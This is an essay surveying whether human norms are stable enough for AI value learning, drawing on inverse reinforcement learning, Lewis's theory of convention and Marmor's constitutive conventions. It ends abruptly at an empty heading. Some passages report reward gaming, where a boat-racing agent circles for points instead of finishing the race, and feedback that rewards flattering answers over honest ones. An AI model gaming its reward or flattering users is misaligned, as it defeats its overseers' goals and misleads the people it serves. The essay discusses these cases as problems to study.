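# Is There a Stable Background of Human Norms for Value Learning to Target?

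## What value learning needs from human norms

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or feedback, and then acts on the result. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people who use them or live with them want. Writing the objective down in advance, the obvious alternative, has proved hard. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with game points. The system scored highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the case to argue that such errors are routine, because nobody can list the right reward for every situation a machine may meet.

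When an owner tells a household robot to clean the living room, the instruction leaves a lot out. To do the job acceptably, the robot must work out that the papers on the desk are work and not litter, that it should wash the mug with cold coffee in it but leave the one somebody is still drinking from, and that it should not vacuum around a sleeping guest. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a paper on robots of this kind, attributes the gap to speakers' ordinary habit of omitting whatever they assume the context supplies. Researchers have begun to test such cases. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, a robot on its way to clean a bathroom sees someone inside, and the correct response is to stop before the door and wait or turn back.

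### How a system infers what people value

The *value learning* page on the online forum LessWrong reproduces an early formal proposal. A designer gives the system a set of possible utility functions instead of a single one. Each function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The system gives each function a probability, revises the probabilities as it interacts with people, and compares actions by their expected value across the set.

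Suppose the cleaning robot initially thinks it equally likely that the owner wants to keep the papers or wants them gone. It then sees the owner straighten the pile and put it back, which is, say, nine times as likely if the owner wants to keep them. The probability that the owner wants to keep them rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If binning unwanted papers has a value of 1 and binning wanted ones has a value of −10, the expected value of binning them is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9, so the robot leaves them alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that would best explain an agent's observed choices, is one version of the same idea.

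A robot can learn what a person values without seeing them act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot enters a room where a person has been moving about for some time and finds a vase unbroken. Relatively few ways of moving through the room would leave the vase intact, so the robot can infer that the person cared about it. But the philosopher de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that people care about far more than they ever get to show through their actions, and a system has to predict the rest.

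All of these inferences assume something about what they are trying to infer. The calculation about the papers, for example, is useful only if one of the candidates is right and stays right while the evidence comes in.

Much of what the robot has to infer is also shared by many people, not just its owner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a hired worker, both carrying boxes across a room with a vase in the path. A robot with a reward for boxes and no penalty for breakage ignores the vase. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around the vase because she interprets the contract in light of law and custom, under which people would blame her, charge her or stop hiring her if she broke it. This law and custom is part of the normative background, the shared norms, conventions and practices that people use to understand and judge actions and instructions.

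*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models draw on that background. For example, someone in a shared kitchen might ask for a mug when one clean mug and two with leftover coffee are within reach. A person serving drinks means the clean one, while a person washing up probably means a dirty one. The researchers wrote 120 scenes of this sort, showed them to 210 people (six scenes each), and kept the 51 in which the object expected under the norm won or tied the vote. They then generated 9,000 variants of these scenes to test twelve models. GPT-4.1, the best performer, chose the expected object about 60 per cent of the time. With a list of the norms added to the prompt, it reached 99.6 per cent, and the other eleven improved too. The models could mostly apply a stated norm but were much worse at finding the relevant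 one unaided. Most of them were small even for their time, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The human answers deserve more attention, because even in the 51 scenes kept, between 31 and 65 per cent of answers, depending on the norm, named the expected object alone.

### Regularities, norms and conventions

A regularity is anything people do repeatedly, including things no one would call a custom, such as eating, sleeping and breathing. A norm is a standard by which a group treats behaviour as acceptable or not. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) finds that the social sciences' uses of the word share a core idea, that a group collectively approves or disapproves of some behaviour and backs this up with sanctions. Sanctions are responses that penalise a violation, from an awkward silence to exclusion from the group. Her example is a motorcycle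 club whose members all wear a red bandanna because the others do and would take offence at a bare head. If the rest of the club vanished, the last member could go on wearing the bandanna, but he would no longer be following a norm.

A robot that inferred norms only from regularities in behavior could miss some norms and mistake some habits for norms. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagines a social circle in which one ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, although hardly anyone still does. A robot that counted notes would conclude that there was no such norm. If it saw its owner drop a coat on the same chair every evening, it might also conclude that the coat belongs there, when this is only a habit and the owner would be glad to see the coat hung up.

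A convention is a norm that people follow partly because others do, where a different norm could have served the same purpose. Examples are which cupboard holds the mugs in a household and driving on the right in the United States, the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Such conventions can need very little policing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, a review of Bicchieri's book of that name, describes how she contrasts them with norms that people are tempted to break, which may need the expectation of disapproval and punishment to hold. Once everyone keeps to one side of the road, nobody is tempted to cross over, so expecting others to keep to it can be enough.

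### Lewis's account and the driving game

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book. It starts from a coordination problem, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to make them fit. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can each keep left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1; otherwise each gets 0. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

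| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both keep left, a driver who switches alone sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The same holds if both keep right. In the two mismatched cells, either driver would gain by switching alone. A combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone is a Nash equilibrium, and the two matching cells are the only equilibria in which each driver definitely picks one side. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin, for an average payoff of one half, but this equilibrium is unstable. If A thinks that B will keep left with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is *p* from keeping left and 1 − *p* from keeping right. A is indifferent when *p* is exactly one half. If A thinks B is even slightly more likely to choose one side, A does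 better by choosing that side too. The same is true for B, so both end up keeping left or both end up keeping right.

The side in force is arbitrary, because swapping the labels "left" and "right" would leave every payoff in the table the same, so nothing in the drivers' interests favours either side. It is still binding, because a driver who is 99 per cent sure that oncoming cars will keep right can expect 0.99 from keeping right and 0.01 from keeping left, whatever she thinks of the rule. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, attribute this expectation to precedent. People facing the problem for the first time do whatever occurs to them, and some of them happen to match. Each success gives everybody more reason to expect the same again, without anyone having to propose a rule or agree to one.

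Lewis's definition states this as conditions on a population. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to, when everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, when everyone prefers general conformity provided that all but one conform, and when everyone would have preferred conformity to some rival regularity on the same terms. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the conditions to permit occasional exceptions. The condition about a rival regularity makes the convention arbitrary, and the preference for general conformity gives people a reason to conform when others do.

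The definition doesn't mention what anyone ought to do. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms anyway. For example, a driver who crosses to the wrong side of the road acts against her own preferences and everyone else's, and other people will reproach or distrust her for it. Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in principle keep up a Lewisian convention without ever treating it as a standard. Andrei Marmor, among others, denies that every convention solves a coordination problem.

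The game matters for value learning because it shows that payoffs alone do not determine behaviour. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook unit, uses the choice of driving side to introduce games with more than one equilibrium. A system could learn everything about what drivers want, including to arrive safely, and still not know which side to drive on until it learned the convention. It also cannot infer what people want from the conventions they follow. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular, so a system that took conformity for approval would conclude that people approve of norms they dislike.

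### Four meanings of a stable background

"Stable" can mean four things here: that the people concerned share the norms, that the norms change slowly, that there is a fact about which norm is in force and data could reveal it, or that a system's learning the norms does not change them. In each of the following cases, one of these conditions fails while the other three hold, so none of them guarantees any other.

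People's standards of tidiness are often stable without being shared. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes simulated owners of a household robot. Two of them want everything in the bathroom cleaned, but one wants the cleaning supplies left on the counter and the other wants all the decorations put in containers or out of sight. Real people might keep such tastes for decades, show them plainly every day, and not change them because a robot was watching, but what the robot learned in one house would still be wrong for a neighbor with different tastes.

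The side of the road people drive on is public and easy to observe, but it can change fast. According to Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004), British Columbia drove on the left while Quebec and Ontario drove on the right, and in the 1920s Canada began moving to driving on the right everywhere. A province can't switch gradually, because drivers who choose different sides get the zero payoffs in Lewis's game. Both before and after the switch, everyone shares a rule that an observer could learn in a few minutes at the roadside. But a system that relied on ten years of observations from before the switch would drive on the wrong side after it.

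An old norm that everyone shares can also leave questions open. Suppose a family has walked round the same vase for thirty years. Their behavior fits both "never knock it over" and "never knock it over unless a life depends on it." Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment trauma patients urgently need, and then that the vase is sacred to those patients. The family may have a settled view about such a case that their behavior has never shown, or no view at all. Either way, more of the same behavior would not settle the question.

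In the last case, the robot changes the norm it is trying to learn. For years everyone in the household has kept the mugs in the left-hand cupboard, and anyone could see this. The robot misreads a few untidy days and puts one or two mugs on the right. The residents start looking for mugs there, then putting them there themselves, and eventually they grumble at a visitor who uses the left. The change is gradual, and at each stage the family largely agrees on where mugs go and a patient observer could tell what the practice was. But conventions persist through precedent, and the robot has now set some of the precedents. Its record of the household therefore partly reflects its own mistakes, and later observations will seem to confirm them.

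Writers disagree about how stable human norms are in these ways, and their views fall roughly into four groups. The first is that a fixed target exists because human values have a definite structure (a "generative rational structure", in de Font-Reaulx's words) that a system can infer from limited evidence. The second, which draws on Marmor, is that norms come in layers, where slow-changing conventions that meet basic social needs lie beneath local forms that change more easily. The third is that rules ultimately rest on shared practice, because if applying a rule always required another rule, no rule could ever be applied. The fourth, represented by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is that groups continually remake their norms, so a system has to learn to read and predict a community's judgements, whatever their content.

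## The case for a fixed target that behaviour reveals

The strongest version of this view accepts that customs differ between households and change over the years, but holds that people have definite, stable underlying values and that their behaviour provides enough information to infer them. Most of the founding work dates from 2004 to 2018. De Font-Reaulx now defends a version of the view, as does *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay from late 2025.

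### Ambitious value learning

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the most demanding form of value learning, in which a system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The function should capture what people care about, so that a system better than people at pursuing it could improve the world more than they could themselves. Much inverse reinforcement learning has the more modest goal of imitating a human performer, whom it can at best match.

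Shah offered ambitious value learning as a way to define the behaviour that people would want from an AI system. He assumed unlimited computing power and data, so that a researcher could put a person in any simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what the person did. These assumptions remove several practical problems, such as the system having to act on a half-learned utility function. The idea is attractive because people are bad at writing objectives down, while machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number when it has enough data. But Shah thought the project was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

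### From choices to values

To get from choices to values, a system needs a model of how values produce choices. People sometimes choose badly, so the usual model makes better options more likely without making them certain. The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the value the person places on the action and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. Dividing by the total over all the available actions turns these quantities into probabilities:

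P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × V) over every available action

Suppose a robot's owner values tea at 3 and coffee at 1, and β is 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so she chooses tea with probability 20.1 ÷ 22.8, or about 0.88. Only the gap of 2 matters, so values of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. If β were 0, she would choose at random, and if it were 3, she would choose tea 99.8 per cent of the time.

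The robot runs this calculation backwards. If it sees her choose tea 88 times out of 100 and takes β to be 1, it estimates the gap as the natural logarithm of 88 ÷ 12, which is about 2. The robot can still learn which drink she prefers even though she sometimes chooses the other. If it knows that the gap is 2 but not which drink she prefers, and starts with even odds, each tea she chooses multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by about 7.4, and each coffee divides them by the same amount. After four teas and one coffee, the odds that she prefers tea are about 400 to 1.

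Mistakes therefore average out as evidence accumulates, provided her values stay the same. If she chose tea 88 times in the first hundred mornings, lost her taste for it, and chose it 12 times in the next hundred, the total would be 100 out of 200. The robot would estimate a gap of zero and conclude that she didn't care which drink she got, even though she had a preference in both periods.

The robot also has to be right about β. A gap of 4 with a β of 0.5 produces the same 0.88, and researchers have proved that the general difficulty extends well beyond β. People's choices may also differ from what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position* that users report valuing honesty in AI systems, yet their feedback rewards systems that agree with them. If a user picked the flattering answer over the honest one 88 per cent of the time, the model would assign the flattering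 answer a value 2 higher, even if the user said they wanted the truth.

The choice model thus presupposes values that stay still, and the reasons for expecting such values have to come from elsewhere.

### Shared needs and psychology

People belong to one species and have much the same bodies and emotions. Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that this shared emotional psychology is such a constant background to human dealings that people don't notice it. Someone who proposes to give an AI ten moral commandments is picturing their effect on a human student, who already has hundreds of human drives to interpret them with, whereas the AI would have only the commandments.

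*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* uses the shared background to define human values, as people's evolved adaptations about which outcomes they prefer. These include what individuals want for themselves, such as all the money in every bank in town, and the compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to somebody else. Under this definition, a system trying to work out what "human values" means could look for the answer in a field of science, evolutionary psychology. The essay acknowledges that the field is immature and that many of its hypotheses are still just plausible stories.

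It also admits that evolved intuitions do not add up to a utility function, only to an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Take three possible futures: a society that puts individual freedom first, a society that puts group cohesion first, and human extinction. Human intuitions clearly rank both societies above extinction but don't clearly rank one society above the other. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ordering, and so do 2, 3 and 0, but a powerful system would build quite different worlds depending on which set it used. Some of the gaps might close if preferences varied with circumstances in a regular way. The author suggests, in a reply to a reader, that people who grow up in a society under threat may consistently give cohesion more weight. That tendency would then be part of the target.

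*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also starts from evolution, but concludes that different circumstances trigger different human values, which are often inconsistent. It argues that this inconsistency helps people adapt to unpredictable dangers and opportunities, and it denies that the many values in human writing reduce to a single utility function. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes that AI systems can absorb evolved moral regularities from the data that people produce, and that future systems might adopt similar values because doing so is rational. Adopting them is rational only while the systems live in a society of agents where cooperation benefits everyone, a condition that a system much more powerful than the others might not meet.

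Shared psychology plausibly makes values about broad needs, such as staying alive and healthy, both common to most people and slow to change. Cross-cultural data is needed to show how much further the agreement extends. Shared psychology doesn't determine details such as which cupboard the mugs belong in, and it may produce some values that people would rather a system did not pursue. One reader of the evolutionary essay objected that evolved human values include loyalty to one's own tribe and a taste for dominance, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development.

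### Agreement after reflection

People with the same needs still disagree, sometimes because they are misinformed or haven't thought for long. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. In other cases, correcting a factual mistake is not enough. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his actual motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing.

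Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone at once. A very advanced AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act where the predicted wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, calls it far too difficult a target for a first attempt at advanced AI.

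The case for convergence is that much disagreement depends on false beliefs, arguments people haven't heard, and motives they haven't noticed in themselves. Someone determined to take revenge on a rival family might change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. If enough disagreements are like this, removing the errors brings people closer together, even if they start far apart.

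Yudkowsky describes three obstacles to extrapolating what people would want. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. The system would weigh the remaining wishes by strength as well as number, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It would not need to predict each individual exactly. It might, for example, be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to a proposition.

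None of this guarantees agreement. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single moral theory everyone would discover, and he accepted that enough disagreement would make the scheme unworkable. Arbital proposes that the system act only where people's values cohere. If nearly everyone would object to an AI converting them into paperclips but people would still differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the conversion and let people choose their own toppings.

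Even one person may have no consistent ranking of toppings. Someone might choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give onions both a higher and a lower number than mushrooms. Arbital replies that one could still help this person by letting them choose and making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. This is sensible, but it gives up the idea that the person has a utility function to find.

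Norms could converge even if today's don't last. Yudkowsky expects reflection to condemn some practices that now seem harmless, as later generations condemned slavery. But convergence requires that there be a fact about where reflection would lead, and that most people would end up in roughly the same place. The order in which people meet arguments could undermine both conditions. In the discussion beneath Shah's post, one participant suggested that two people could end up with different life goals if each heard a convincing moral argument that the other missed. Another accepted the point but hoped that the outcomes would cluster around what he already considered most important. No experiment has run the full extrapolation to test that hope.

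The proposal also requires much more information than behaviour provides. Yudkowsky imagines a system with a detailed model of each person's mind, perhaps even a complete readout of the brain. The system would also influence the future it was predicting, because its conclusions would be one of the main forces shaping what people came to value. In 2004 he was still looking for a way to keep the calculation from becoming an infinite recursion. The argument therefore gives some support to the idea that people's values would converge, but it does not show that the values they converged on would be independent of the system.

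Recent writers mostly still appeal to reflection but require less agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might widely converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, but argues that a good future is more likely to come from partial convergence combined with trade between people who still disagree. Its companion piece, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, lists things that could block convergence, including false ideas that spread well and early decisions that limit later generations' choices. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. Leibo and colleagues reject the expectation of convergence altogether.

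### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx's argument starts with one person and does not require people to agree. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He doesn't need a record of how the cousin behaves around scorpions, because the cousin presumably values health and an uninjured body, and a scorpion threatens both.

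Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that people hold them for the sake of something else. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for calculating them. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), which is what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

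The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, gets no pleasure from the injection itself, and believes that it cuts her risk of flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The vaccination is then worth (−10 × 0.04) − (−10 × 0.10) = 0.6 to her. If she were already immune, the two risks would be equal and the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

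A system could also reason in the other direction. It sees Miriam get the injection, infers that she wants to avoid flu, and predicts that she would value other protection against it. De Font-Reaulx objects that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning discards this information. It may infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and so have no basis for predicting that she wants anything else that prevents flu. A utility function can represent that she prefers vaccination to no vaccination, but not why. Sotala had already found the standard concept of preference insufficient in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, and defined values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

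The formula also shows how norms can change while the underlying values stay fixed. In Lewis's driving game, a driver who believes that oncoming cars keep right with probability *p* can expect a payoff of *p* from keeping right and 1 − *p* from keeping left. The formula therefore values keeping right at 2*p* − 1, which is 0.98 when *p* is 0.99 and −0.98 when *p* is 0.01. When British Columbia switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, a driver's value for keeping right could have gone from −0.98 to 0.98 while the driver cared just as much about arriving safely. A defender of the fixed target can explain many other changes in custom the same way.

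But the system still has to learn *p* from what other drivers do. The formula also leaves open where the basic values come from. The prediction about Macron's cousin works because nearly everyone wants to avoid injury, so it relies on the argument from shared needs. If a family treats a vase as sacred, almost all of its value lies in r(o), and reasoning about safety or convenience would not reveal it. De Font-Reaulx accepts that many different values can produce the same behaviour. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Already knowing that the shopper hates anchovies would favour the second explanation.

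He also leaves open whether the system should target what people want or what they would want if better informed. Suppose a man values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. The system can work out both that he wants cigarettes and that he wouldn't want them if he knew the facts. Targeting the second preference would be a small step towards Yudkowsky's extrapolation, and behaviour alone can't establish whether the system should take it.

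### Learning what not to do

In 2019, Shah proposed the more modest goal of having AI systems infer and follow human norms. He reasoned that ordinary research will keep making systems better at getting things done, and that catastrophe comes from a capable system that doesn't know what it must not do. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and a system might likewise infer from a clean carpet that nobody should walk on it in muddy shoes.

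A learner needs less information to follow norms of this kind, because they rule some actions out and leave the rest open. If a robot could cross a room by ten routes and would knock over a vase on three of them, it needs to know to avoid those three but doesn't need to rank the other seven. People also seem to be fairly good at learning their society's norms, even though they struggle to say what their own values are, so researchers can check a system against many familiar cases. Shah suggested building on work in which an AI agent has to fit into a team it has never practised with. Such a system would not know what humanity ultimately wants, and people would continue to decide that, with AI systems as their tools.

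In the other versions of the view, too, people agree most about what to avoid. The evolutionary essay's most definite claims are about extinction. Yudkowsky would require less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. He thinks that if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should stop anyone from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill people's lives with them.

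Shah's proposal depends on the members of a group sharing a norm now and showing it in ways a newcomer can detect. The norm need not last forever, as long as the system keeps learning. Shah thought that a system with a permanently fixed list would very likely find some harmful plan that the list did not forbid, and that the learned norms might have to change as fast as the world did. He also saw no obvious way to express norm-following as maximising something, which makes it hard to combine with common methods of building AI.

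A system could also learn a group's norms correctly and do harm by following them. Kazeev and Phan warn that where people treat bribery as ordinary, a system fitted to local preferences would come under pressure to help arrange the payments. They would leave conventions and legitimate trade-offs to each community but hold every system to minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They say these standards reflect what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want. But they would test systems against external benchmarks rather than what people reward in practice, so that part of the target would no longer come from behaviour.

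## Constitutive and deep conventions

A defender of the fixed target treats customs as means to things people already want, just as traffic rules help people arrive safely. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor accepts this account of traffic rules but denies that it fits chess, painting or law. Nobody could have wanted to checkmate a king before chess existed. If he is right, some human values exist only because a practice created them.

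*Convention for One*, a recent paper on the conventions people keep with themselves, still describes Lewis's analysis of convention as arguably the received view. Marmor's *Social Conventions* (2009) challenges that analysis. Marmor widens the definition of a convention and distinguishes conventions that solve an existing problem from those that create a practice, and deep conventions from surface ones.

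### Marmor's three conditions

Giudice (2010), in a review of *Social Conventions*, quotes the definition in full. In slightly simpler words, a rule R is a convention in a population when:

1. The population normally follows R in the relevant circumstances.
2. Its members have a reason, A, to follow R in those circumstances. A may combine several reasons.
3. There is at least one rival rule, S, that A would have given them sufficient reason to follow if they had generally followed S instead, at least partly because S was the rule they generally followed. Following both rules at once is impossible or pointless.

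In a country where acquaintances shake hands when they meet, R is the handshake, A is whatever reason people have to acknowledge one another, and S might be a bow. If everyone there had bowed instead, A would have been a reason to bow. So A explains why people greet each other but not why they shake hands, and a newcomer has to watch others to learn which greeting A supports.

Marmor says his definition of convention differs from Lewis's in two ways. It allows conventions to serve any number of functions besides solving coordination problems, and it refers to people's reasons, not their subjective preferences. For example, a man who dislikes touching strangers may still have a reason to shake hands.

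The three conditions also leave out the common knowledge that Lewis required. The legal theorist Maksymilian Del Mar objected that a norm has no alternative, in the relevant sense, unless its followers know of one. Marmor (2019), in *Conventions, Reasons and the Law*, replied that this is a different notion of arbitrariness from the one under debate. By his definition, villagers who have never heard of bowing can have a convention of shaking hands. A robot could not rely on these villagers to say which of their norms are conventional, since they may think shaking hands is the only way to greet anyone.

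Del Mar also objects, in *Marmor's Social Conventions* (2011), that explaining conventions by reasons for action works when a practice becomes problematic and people have to justify themselves, but does not adequately explain how fluently they act in familiar surroundings. Someone who has walked round the same vase for thirty years probably does so without thinking of a reason. Marmor can answer that a reason may exist without anyone having it in mind, but this leaves the fluency unexplained. Celano (2016) tries to explain it with "pre-conventions", which are neither rules nor mere regularities.

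In a review of Marmor's *Foundations of Institutional Reality*, Chilovi (2024) borrows a counterexample from Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues to the requirement that people normally follow the rule. In an imaginary community, everyone accepts that nobody may urinate in public swimming pools, but nearly everyone secretly does. They feel guilty afterwards, and they are outraged when they catch somebody else doing it. Intuitively, the community has a rule, although hardly anyone follows it. Chilovi uses the example against Marmor's later account of social rules, which also requires most members to conform, but it applies equally to the earlier condition. As with Gilbert's thank-you notes, a system that only measured compliance would miss the rule, but people's reactions to anyone caught breaking it could reveal it.

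Marmor also thought that a convention needs more than one person. He argued in 1996 that coordination problems come from each agent's ignorance of what the others are doing, and that a person is not ignorant of their own past behaviour. *Convention for One* replies that people forget. Kate sometimes takes her morning pill in the middle of the night and can't remember later whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over to signal to herself that she has. The opposite code would work just as well, so her solution is arbitrary, like driving on the right. If a robot stood the bottle up again while tidying, Kate would think she hadn't taken the pill and might take a second one.

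### Why chess is not like driving

The philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules, which govern something people do anyway, from constitutive rules, which create a new form of behaviour. People would eat without table manners, but without the rules of chess, someone who pushed a bishop across a board would only be moving wood. The distinction isn't entirely sharp, because the rules of chess also regulate how people move the wood, and the rule about which side of the road to drive on also creates a new kind of act, driving on the wrong side.

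Marmor draws a similar distinction between the coordination conventions Lewis described, which solve problems that existed before them, and constitutive conventions, which help create the practices they govern.

Marmor gives two arguments that chess belongs with the constitutive conventions. The first is that before chess existed, there was no coordination problem for it to solve. One can make up a problem, such as two people wanting to play some intellectual board game, but Marmor considers it too abstract and underspecified to count as a coordination problem. The second argument compares explanations. If a driver is asked why she drives on the right, she can sensibly say that she needs to coordinate with other drivers, but it would be baffling if a chess player said she was playing because she needed to coordinate with her opponent.

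The difference shows up when one writes down the payoffs. An observer could fill in Lewis's driving table before any rule of the road existed. But suppose that two people who have never heard of chess want a board game. Their payoff might be 1 for any absorbing contest that they both play by the same rules. Chess would get a 1, but so would go, draughts and a vast number of games that nobody has invented. An observer could not learn from these payoffs that chess has bishops, or why a player might be proud of giving up her queen to win six moves later.

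Marmor (1996) argues in *On Convention* that one can specify what people prefer, and the problem they face, independently of the coordination conventions they follow. This is not possible for conventions that create an autonomous practice, because they constitute the point of the practice and the values inherent in it. The rules of chess, for example, determine what counts as winning, and therefore what counts as a clever defence or a wasted move. A person in a world without chess could not aim to win at it, find a clever defence or avoid wasting a move.

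### A rule compared with a whole practice

Giudice thinks Marmor's comparison between driving and chess goes wrong because it sets the reason for one traffic rule against the reason for playing an entire game. If Marmor had compared one rule with another, the contrast might have disappeared. Two players who disagree about how the rook moves cannot finish a game, just as two drivers who disagree about the side of the road cannot safely pass. Lewis's table also fits the chess case if "left" and "right" are replaced with two ways of moving the rook.

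The contrast between coordination and constitutive conventions also weakens when whole practices are compared. A person accepts a system of traffic laws for the common good or to avoid harm, and it would be as odd for her to give coordination as her ultimate purpose as it would be for the chess player. Giudice considers a compromise in which coordination conventions are particular norms and constitutive conventions are entire practices, but Marmor would then have to give up his starting assumption that all conventions are norms.

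Giudice also asks what problem a constitutive convention solves. Marmor describes such conventions as responses to complex social and human needs, but Giudice finds no criteria for recognising such needs. A committed follower of Lewis could say that choosing a board game is a very abstract and difficult coordination problem. Marmor would need to explain how abstract a problem must be before it no longer counts as a coordination problem.

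In his 2019 defence, Marmor responds to a related proposal by the legal philosopher Gerald Postema, who wanted to stretch the notion of coordination to cover the foundations of law. Marmor argues that insisting on coordination belittles human inventiveness, because people don't only solve problems they already have. They also create practices they consider worth engaging in, including the practice of law. This is a good reason to doubt that every practice began as the solution to a problem, but it does not supply the threshold Giudice asked for.

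Giudice's objection seriously weakens the idea that the rules of chess are different in kind from the rules of the road, but it weakens the claim about values much less. In the driving table, 1 stands for passing safely, which an observer can describe without mentioning a convention, whereas in the rook table it stands for a playable game of chess. A critic could say that the 1 in the rook table really stands for an enjoyable afternoon, which people wanted long before chess. That may be true of a casual player, but it is hard to believe of someone who has studied endgames for twenty years and would not accept an equally enjoyable afternoon of cards.

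### Constitutive rules and the choice to play by them

Some philosophers object that constitutive rules are not conventions. Searle held that winning by checkmate is a rule of chess, while making the king larger than the pawns is a convention. Players could use a small king and still play chess. Timothy Williamson argued more generally that an alternative can replace a convention, whereas a constitutive rule is essential to the act it governs. If bishops moved like rooks, people would be playing some other game, so within chess the bishop's rule has no alternative.

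One can accept this and still call chess conventional. Rules written for a game that nobody plays define that game, but they are only what John Rawls called a blueprint, and they bind no one until a group takes up the game. The group could have taken up a different one. The diagonal move is therefore essential to chess, but it is a matter of convention that the group plays chess rather than another game.

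*Conventions and Status Functions* (2022) distinguishes sharply between constitutive rules and conventions. A status function is one that an object can perform only because people collectively accept that the object has it, such as a piece of wood serving as a pawn. The paper argues that assigning a status function always involves a convention in which a group intends to follow a shared plan, although a different plan would have worked about as well. Its simplest case is a book club whose members settle on arriving at eight o'clock instead of a quarter to. The paper describes the members' intentions to do something together, whereas Lewis would describe their preferences and expectations. The members might form these intentions by explicit agreement or by falling into a pattern.

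On this view, Marmor's constitutive convention combines a definition, which could not be otherwise, with a choice, which could. A learner would have to find out the rules of a practice, which it can get from a rulebook, and whether the people in front of it are engaged in that practice, which it can learn only from them.

Even a practice in force may involve more than its constitutive rules. Searle held that playing chess consists in acting in accordance with the appropriate rules, but *Can Constitutive Rules Create a Practice?* denies that such rules are necessary and sufficient for a practice. Two people who make legal chess moves at random, without caring who wins, obey every rule about how the pieces move, but they are hardly playing. They would fail at draughts in the same way, so what is missing is not specific to chess.

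### Deep and surface conventions

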